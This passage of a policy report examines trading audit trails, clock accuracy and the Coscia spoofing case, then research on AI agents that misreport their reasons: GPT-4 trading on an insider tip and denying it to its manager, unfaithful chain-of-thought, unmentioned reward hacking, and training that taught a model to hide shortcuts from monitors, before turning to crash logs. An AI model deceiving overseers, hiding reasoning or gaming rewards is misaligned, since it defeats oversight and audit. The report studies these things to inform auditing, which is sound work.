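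These fields answer part of the question that Nian and colleagues call responsibility attribution, but each has room for only one name. When several algorithms share in the execution, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. For a group of LLM agents that research, debate and then place a trade, one code would hide most of the chain of decisions.

If a firm retrains a trading model on last month's prices, the model may trade quite differently even though its code and, on paper, its strategy stay the same. The wording of RTS 22 doesn't clearly require a new identifier in that case. An auditor who found the same identifier on orders from March and June therefore could not assume that the same version of the model had placed them.

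RTS 6 partly fills this gap. It requires firms to have controls such as real-time alerts and order cancellation, and to record every material change to their trading software, including when it was made, who made and approved it, and what it changed. High-frequency firms, which use very fast programs to send large numbers of orders, must also record each order immediately after submission and keep the record for five years. Venues also keep their order records for five years, so an auditor can compare the two.

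Europe has no central database like the CAT. Regulators receive reports of completed trades by the next working day, but venues hand over their order records only when a regulator asks for them. An investigator who suspects a program of placing orders in Paris to move a price in Frankfurt has to obtain the order records from both venues and combine them.

### Two clocks that may each be 50 milliseconds out

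When an investigator combines records from two firms, the sequence of events depends on the accuracy of both firms' clocks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, requires most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time. In November 2026 the SEC proposed a federal rule with the same limit, but with one second allowed for clocks that firms use only for manual orders. Firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

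Suppose Firm A stamps a cancellation with time *a*, and Firm B stamps a purchase with a later time *b*. The cancellation really happened somewhere between *a* − 50 and *a* + 50 milliseconds, and the purchase somewhere between *b* − 50 and *b* + 50. The true gap between them therefore lies between

(*b* − *a*) − 100 and (*b* − *a*) + 100 milliseconds.

If the lower figure is negative, the purchase may have come first, whatever the time stamps suggest.

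| A's cancellation | B's purchase | True gap (ms) | Can an auditor put them in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.030 | −70 to +130 | No |
| 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.100 | 0 to +200 | Not quite, as they may have been simultaneous |
| 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.130 | +30 to +230 | Yes, the cancellation came first |

So the clocks alone cannot show which of two events came first if their timestamps are 100 milliseconds apart or less. That is a long time in a modern market. The single stock in the data that Balch and colleagues used averaged 2.4 order events every 100 milliseconds.

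European rules require much more accurate clocks. RTS 25, as adopted in 2016, allows high-frequency firms and the fastest venues an error of 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds). The limit is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. For two high-frequency firms, the order of events is therefore uncertain when their timestamps are within 0.2 milliseconds of each other, compared with 100 milliseconds in the United States.

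An auditor can often work out the sequence of events without comparing clocks. A venue numbers the events it handles, so their sequence there is certain. Links between records can also show which event came first. If a broker stamps the routing of an order at 10:00:00.040 and the exchange stamps its receipt at 10:00:00.010, the clocks disagree, but the routing must have come first. The sequence remains uncertain for events at different firms with no message passing between them. An auditor needs that sequence to judge whether one firm's program was reacting to another's.

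### How prosecutors proved intent in *United States v. Coscia*

Even a perfectly ordered record with an algorithm's identifying code in every row would not show what the algorithm was for. European regulators can demand a description of a firm's trading strategy, but the firm writes that description itself. This gap matters most for offences that depend on purpose, such as spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. A spoofing order suggests supply or demand that isn't there. Ordinary traders also cancel orders routinely, so a cancelled order is criminal only if the trader intended to cancel it when placing it.

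In 2011 Michael Coscia, who ran a small futures trading firm, hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs. To buy cheaply, a program first placed a small buy order a little below the market price, then large sell orders. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and the small order went through. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the reverse to sell at a higher price. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, according to the federal appeals court in Chicago, which upheld Coscia's conviction in 2017. The programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in under three months and earned him $1.4 million.

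Much of the evidence against Coscia came from order records. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones. On another exchange, just 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders that other high-frequency traders placed. Coscia replied that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open, and a few people did. His lawyers also pointed to lawful order types that include an instruction to cancel, such as "fill or kill" orders, which are cancelled unless they trade in full immediately. The court answered that these lawful orders are cancelled only if some condition is met, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade.

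Order records alone can show that difference to be very likely, but there was better evidence at the trial. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs fitted this account. They cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, once the small order had traded, or if any part of a large order began to trade. It is hard to think of an honest reason for cancelling an order because it has begun to trade.

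Suppose a firm trains a model to trade in a simulated market and rewards it only for profit. The model learns to place large orders and withdraw them because doing so is profitable. Its code number would lead an investigator to the right model, and its pattern of fills might look like Coscia's. But there would be no witness like Park, because nobody asked for a decoy, and no line of code would cancel an order when it starts to trade.

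The best substitute is probably a record of what the people at the firm knew and chose. They wrote the reward, decided whether to penalise cancelled orders, ran tests before release and received alerts afterwards. A manager who saw the pattern in a test and released the model anyway would be in a similar position to Coscia. Convicting a manager who never looked would be harder, because the CFTC interprets spoofing as requiring more than recklessness. This gives a careless firm some reason not to look, unless another rule requires it to test and keep the results.

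An investigator could also test the model by replaying its trading with and without a small buy order waiting. If it places large sell orders when the small order is there, and stops when the small order is removed, then the large orders served the small one. The replay would show how the orders affected the model's profits, but not what any person intended, so it would be most useful under laws that don't depend on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, orders can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price. Such a case would rely mainly on the order record and less on Park's testimony.

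### Cost, privacy and the cuts to the US system

The CAT handles far more data than its 2016 plan allowed for. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but by 2024 the system was taking in 154 trillion events. Much of the growth came from options, where programs constantly revise their quotes. The median number of options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Costs also rose. The SEC had expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. Building it had already cost over $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

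At 2024's volume, $248 million is about $1.60 per million events, so each record costs very little. The expense comes from keeping so many records and from linking, correcting and relinking them several times within a week.

The privacy objection concerns the original plan, which would have put the names, addresses and social security numbers of ordinary investors in the database. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers, as Randall reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). A lapse with sensitive data at the SEC itself in 2026 supported the critics' case.

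The CAT is, however, US regulators' only source of data on orders across all markets. The SEC uses it to investigate spoofing, for which blue sheets are of little use because they contain no cancellations. The New York Stock Exchange has defended the customer codes, saying it needs them to meet its supervisory duties. Without them, regulators would have to send brokers many more requests for data.

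The SEC has mostly accepted the criticism but kept the core of the system. It began to relax the rules on options quotes in December 2024, and in September 2025 it loosened the deadlines for linking records and the requirements for reprocessing late ones. In January 2026 it permanently ended the requirement to collect customers' names, addresses and years of birth, and let the exchanges delete those they already had. An amendment in March 2026 allowed the exchanges to delete most data after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months. Spoken orders on exchange floors are exempt until July 2030. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

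An auditor can tolerate the loss of customers' names because the trading remains under a customer code and brokers still know who their customers are, although they have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request. Deleting order records is more serious. Coscia traded in 2011 and stood trial in 2015. If futures exchanges had kept orders for only three years, prosecutors would have had to rely on someone having copied his before they were deleted, while Europe's five-year period would have been long enough.

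On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to go further and run the CAT itself. It would repeal Rule 613, and exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or its contractor. Congress would pay for the system instead of the industry. Randall estimates that the change would remove more than $100 million a year in operating costs, but investors may not notice much difference because the SEC already recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which pass them to brokers, who pass them to customers. The proposal has broad support, including from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, the brokers' main trade group, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The American Securities Association also welcomed it, which is a little surprising because the group fears government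 surveillance, but most of the personal data had been removed from the CAT by then. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

### What firms must keep of an AI agent's work

None of these order records has a field for reasoning, and US regulators have not created one elsewhere. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a July 2026 panel of lawyers, compliance officers and technology suppliers agreed that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specifically for AI. Existing duties apply whether a person or a program did the work, so a broker must keep a document written by an agent if it would have to keep the same document written by an employee.

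That principle is easy to apply to an order, which goes into the CAT either way, but its application to everything that leads up to an order is much less clear. In the September podcast *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discuss what counts as a record. A chatbot's messages to customers almost certainly do, because FINRA treats them as communications with the public. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance check may also count, but a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not. Diana says that compliance staff find it hard to insist on capture for agents that a firm uses internally, and many firms accept the risk. Some compromise by keeping the material longer in their ordinary office software instead of moving it to an archive that prevents changes. That is better than nothing, but such a copy would score poorly on the evidence integrity that Nian and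 colleagues ask for.

FINRA has gone somewhat further in its oversight report for 2026, which has a section on generative AI. It warns that the many steps in an agent's reasoning can make its results hard to trace, and suggests that firms track what their agents do and keep logs of prompts and outputs. These suggestions create no new legal duty. In a 2024 statement on AI in services for retail investors, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) came closer to asking for a decision trace. It expects firms to document how they use AI, including the decision-making process, the data sources, the algorithms and any later changes.

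In the invented NVIDIA trades from the start of this report, much of the record-keeping would be left to the firm. If an American broker's agent had placed the Day 5 order, the CAT would hold its price, size, route and execution, with times accurate to within 50 milliseconds. But no US rule written for AI would require the broker to keep the altered headline or the note the agent stored on Day 1.

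## A trading agent that gave false reasons for its trades

The broker could keep everything its agent writes, including the agent's reasons for each trade, but those reasons may be false. Researchers at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, showed this in a simulated trading firm (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*). They used GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time but has long since been overtaken.

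### The insider tip

GPT-4 managed the firm's share portfolio. It could check prices, place orders and answer messages. Before each step, it wrote its reasoning in a scratchpad that its instructions described as private.

The researchers put the agent under pressure in three ways. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a much better quarter, a search for low-risk and medium-risk trades found nothing promising, and a colleague predicted that the whole market would fall. Then an employee sent a tip about an unannounced merger, adding that using it would be insider trading and that management did not approve.

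In about three-quarters of the runs, GPT-4 bought the shares anyway. The manager then congratulated the agent and asked what information the trade was based on. In about nine in ten of these runs, the agent left out the tip and gave an acceptable reason instead, such as market trends. So roughly two-thirds of all runs included both an insider trade and a false explanation, although nobody had told GPT-4 to break the law or to lie. When the manager asked outright whether the agent had known about the merger beforehand, the agent usually denied it.

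GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when Scheurer and colleagues reduced the pressure or raised the apparent risk of getting caught. Instructions against illegal conduct also lowered the rate, and an explicit ban on insider trading worked best. Removing the scratchpad did not end the deception, but it did remove text that could have revealed it to an auditor.

These figures come from one scenario that the researchers designed to tempt the model, so they can't be used to predict how often a working trading agent would behave this way. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a later case without such pressure, in which an agent from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and a refusal that would have complied with it, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user.

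### Three records of one trade

An auditor of the GPT-4 trade could reach quite different conclusions, depending on which records the firm had kept.

| Record | What it contains | What an auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the manager | The purchase followed market trends | An ordinary, lawful trade |
| Private reasoning | The agent weighed the tip against the risk, bought the shares and decided not to mention the tip | An insider trade, deliberately concealed |
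| Message and order logs | The tip and its warning, then an order for the shares, then the manager's question and the agent's answer | The agent had the tip when it traded, and its answer left this out |

A compliance officer would be most likely to see the report, which is the least useful of the three because nothing in it looks odd. The private reasoning is the most revealing. Although it is still a stated reason, it is credible here because it agrees with the logs.

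The logs show that the agent's answer was incomplete, and they might also give a regulator most of the evidence it needs for an insider trading case. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trade generally counts as based on inside information if the trader was aware of that information when trading, whereas spoofing cases depend on what the trader intended. But the logs can't show whether the agent would have bought the shares without the tip.

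### How often models leave out what influenced them

Many current models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how faithfully this text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They tried six kinds of hint, from a user's opinion to an answer key in the data attached to the question. If a model chose the hinted answer only when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the choice. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

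In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six artificial environments where it could score points by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. For finance, this is the more worrying of the two results, because a firm that trains an agent to make profits may also teach it to exploit flaws in how the firm calculates those profits.

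Planted hints are artificial, and models contradict themselves much less often on ordinary questions. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models gave the same answer to both, with a coherent argument each time, so at least one argument must have been a rationalisation. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These figures aren't comparable with the 25% and 39%, because they count contradictions across all pairs of questions, while Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where a hint had changed the answer.

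Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* (2026) examines twelve open-weight models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted the scores better than model size did. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) gave eleven models wrong hints on questions that each model could usually answer correctly without a hint. Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it chose the same wrong answer without one. The difference was 3 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 38 for its GPT-5.5.

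Another way to measure faithfulness is to ask whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a heart patient or an employee who might resign. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

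NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation, and *A*₁ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has added 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is one-third. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it misled the predictors.

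All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own decision contains some information that an outsider could not supply.

But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would carry on again.

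When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the changed feature was education or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age did not affect how common they were. The models seem to have had most trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task. As far as Mayne and colleagues could tell, the misleading explanations were not mainly attempts to hide bias.

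It isn't clear that larger models will fix this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name a small change to the input that would reverse their answer, and the researchers then tested the change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of changes that reversed the answer. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among the smaller open models but none among the leading commercial ones.

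Public evidence on the newest commercial models is patchy. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic's tests show unfaithful reasoning in every model, but less of it in the more powerful ones. The two companies measure faithfulness differently, so an auditor cannot use their figures to rank the models.

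### What happened when Google's training graded the reasoning

If reasons are often incomplete, a regulator might want to score them and penalise the bad ones. Google did something similar by accident when training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task properly, so developers penalise these shortcuts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a training run in which such a penalty mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

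According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, as measured by its use of related terms. But features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

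If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to about 80, much less than 61%, so the model must also have become vaguer about those. A program that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

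This run was small and not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first. OpenAI had found much the same in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalties on one model's reasoning made cheating less common but did not end it, and the model stopped writing about it.

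A rule that scored explanations could have the same effect. If a regulator lowered a firm's score each time its agent's reasoning mentioned inside information, the firm might train the agent to score better, and the agent could stop mentioning inside information sooner than it stopped trading on it. An instruction to be open would not help much if openness lowered the score. The ratings of clarity and trust that Langley and colleagues wanted for explainable agents would carry a similar risk if firms trained agents on them.

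It would be safer to score what the agent did and keep its reasoning as evidence. The effect of penalizing false reports is less clear. If the regulator uses the logs to prove that a report is false, a firm can avoid the penalty by making its agent's reports agree with the logs, which is mostly what an auditor wants. But this would not improve the agent's stated reasons where the logs can't be used to check them.

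Some ways of scoring reasoning may even make it easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's output, whatever that output is. The reward uses no list of forbidden content and does not depend on a monitor's verdict. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training, and monitoring improved for all three. An auditor, however, needs the reasoning to give the real cause of a trade. If an agent wrote "market trends favour this share" and then bought it, the sentence would be informative about the purchase even if the real cause was the tip.

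### Tasks that need written reasoning

Unpenalised reasoning can be one of the best sources of evidence, even if it is often incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs. When the agent cheated by ending tests early so that they appeared to pass, the detection rates were 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it, according to Naru News.

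A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Dhoot and Hao tested this by hiding a hint to a wrong answer in a small calculation. In one version, A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, and the right answer is supposedly the letter for (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after division by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C. Most models followed such hints about as rarely as they would have picked that wrong answer by chance. When they did follow one, they usually wrote out the calculation. Even the worst model followed hints without showing the calculation at a rate only 5 percentage points above chance.

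Dhoot and Hao warn that this does not show an honest disposition, since a model might ignore a complicated hint only because it can't work it out. They also found that most of the eleven models needed written reasoning to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. No combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%.

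For trading, this is only partly reassuring. An agent that has to split a large order across several exchanges over an afternoon probably needs to work through the problem in writing. But a model can go from "these companies are about to merge" to "buy the shares" in a single step, and it can act just as directly on many of the reasons that matter most in law. GPT-4's deception was similarly easy, which may be why it persisted without the scratchpad.

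Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as describing this range as "greatly expanded" in GPT-6 Astra. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how different parts of development affect this ability and a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. They found that better initial training and some design changes improved the ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the control. They call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make models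 monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Testing a stated reason

The easiest test is to compare the agent's stated reason with the event log. If the agent cites market trends but the log shows that it never requested market data before placing the order, the reason is at best unsupported. If it claims it didn't know about a merger, a single logged message telling it about the merger refutes the claim. The test requires no access to the model, and it works no matter how fluent the false reason is. But if the agent had seen both the tip and a favourable market report, the test can't show which one it acted on.

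In those cases, if the firm has saved the model and its inputs, the auditor can rerun the decision with some inputs changed, as with the altered NVIDIA headline. Suppose the auditor prepares four versions of the situation and runs each 20 times to allow for variation between runs. The invented results below show how often the agent bought the shares:

| | With the market report | Without the market report |
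|---|---|---|
| With the tip | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Without the tip | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Removing the report doesn't change the purchase rate, whether or not the tip is present. Removing the tip reduces the rate from 75% to 5%. The agent therefore gave a false reason when it cited the report, and it left out the actual cause, the tip. If purchases had depended on the report instead, the auditor would have good grounds to believe the agent's explanation, even with the tip in its inbox.

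An auditor who removed only one input at a time could wrongly conclude that neither the tip nor the report mattered. If either alone were enough to prompt a purchase, the agent would still buy with the other missing. The version with both removed shows that they mattered.

The changed inputs also have to be realistic. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests that inserted random words or let a model rewrite the input freely, which in one medical dataset produced impossible patients. They used real cases that resembled the original instead. For the insider trade, the auditor could replace the tip with an ordinary message of similar length from the same colleague, so that the change doesn't make the agent's inbox look unusual.

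Other tests change the explanation and leave the original inputs alone. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model answers a question with its own explanation as supporting text. It then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. In a new session, the model receives the edited version, and the original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended. A changed answer shows that the model responds to the explanation, but not that the explanation produced the first decision. A trading agent might well sell after reading a note rewritten to favour selling, even if it originally bought because of the tip.

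Davies and Bearman recommend using several tests together because each detects a different fault. Planted cues reveal reasons that a model made up after reaching an answer. Changing or removing parts of the chain of thought shows whether the answer depended on them. Paraphrasing the text shows whether the model relied on something in the exact wording that a human reader would miss. An auditor examining one suspicious trade would normally start with the inputs, because the question is usually whether the agent would have placed the order without a particular piece of information.

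## Three vehicle crashes and what their logs showed

The driving software in the next three cases did not record its reasons for acting, so investigators had to infer them from logs. Two of the cars had an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The third had only driver assistance, so its driver had to watch the road throughout. All three cars recorded useful data about their crashes, but the data was much harder for outsiders to get in some cases than in others.

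### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The car scanned the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The ADS logged what these sensors detected, how it classified each object, and where it predicted the object would go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used this log to build a timeline. This is a shortened version of the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

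| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
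| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The ADS predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, a list of its earlier positions. The goal depended on the type of object, so the ADS predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the ADS reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history and started a new one.

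At 5.2 seconds, the lidar detected something that the ADS couldn't identify and classed as "other". The ADS assigned no goal to objects in this class and treated them as stationary. A second later it reclassified the woman as a vehicle. This left it with only one usable position, which couldn't show movement, so it still predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had collected a few positions under the new label, and it predicted a vehicle driving along the left lane. Then the label changed again. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, so if the ADS had kept all her positions since 5.2 seconds, it would have had 3.7 seconds of sideways movement by the time she reached the car's lane.

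The automated driving system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the system's design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

### The one-second delay before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the ADS delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The ADS did not warn the operator when the delay began.

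The car covered about 60 feet during that second. The ADS then applied another rule, which was to brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alarm and slow down gradually. By then braking could not prevent the collision, so the ADS sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The logged speeds suggest that the delay contributed less to the crash than the ADS's earlier failure, over more than four seconds of tracking her, to predict that she would cross the car's path. By a rough calculation, if the ADS had started braking at 1.2 seconds and kept to its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised that limit to 20 m/s² per second. With the new limit, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23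 mph.

The car slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 mph in the last few seconds. The ADS's logged plans show that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which it had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. An ordinary event log would have been misleading, because without the plans the drop in speed looks like a reaction to the woman.

The log recorded when the labels changed, but to explain the ADS's behavior, investigators also had to know that its design made it ignore the earlier positions after a label change. Uber explained the purpose of the one-second delay. Understanding why an ADS acted as it did therefore requires both its logged states and a description of the software version that produced them.

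Uber used the recorded sensor data to test a later version of the software that kept the tracking history. In the simulation, the ADS recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. With sensors assumed to work perfectly, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Both results are plausible, but each company was testing its own product.

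According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the ADS's screen and that neither of her phones was in use before the crash. But streaming records showed that a television show was playing on her account throughout the trip, and the cabin camera recorded her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

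The NTSB needed Uber's help to read the ADS data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber provided a "data summary" and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. A senior Uber employee was in the working group. Volvo's own modules, which stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, gave investigators a second source for the car's movements, and the two sets of data agreed. But only Uber's system had recorded the classifications, so nobody could check those against a second source.

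### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi. It belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators. In January 2024, it filed both reports (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's self-driving passenger services. Cruise had redacted much of Exponent's technical detail.

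Exponent found little fault with how the ADS handled the first impact. To avoid hitting the woman, it would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. A human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on afterwards.

The taxi drove on because the ADS registered a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. After a collision, the ADS either made an emergency stop or pulled over, depending partly on which part of the car was involved. It determined this from the object's last tracked position. That position was wrong because the woman was lying on the road, largely hidden from the lidar sensors used for this step. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.

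The ADS was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The taxi paused for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

The car made its final stop because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the ADS treated as a malfunction. One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the ADS never classified or tracked them after the impact. An auditor with only an event log might have concluded that the car had cautiously stopped, pulled over and stopped again.

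### What Cruise showed and told regulators

The clearest record was a 45-second video from nine of the taxi's cameras. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., less than five hours after the crash, although Cruise's staff received no notice of it until 6:28. By then an engineer had already worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the woman beneath it, and had posted this in the company's chat at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began its meetings with officials that morning. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience then saw and heard:

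| Audience | Video | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second clip without the dragging | That the taxi stopped completely straight after the impact |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Part of the full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Disputed | Nothing |
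| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video | They discussed it in full |

Cruise's staff had prepared for questions about the dragging. In notes from a meeting just before the one with NHTSA, they called it the "Biggest issue candidly". But they planned to show the video without commentary and answer whatever the regulators asked. During the NHTSA meeting, the connection kept failing, and the presenter paused the video at the impact and never restarted it. NHTSA's officials asked nothing about the dragging because they had not seen it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

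Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although NHTSA requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote the report did not know about the dragging, but the senior lawyer who had to approve it did. Cruise left the dragging out again in a second report a week later and corrected this only in the third, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for the change.

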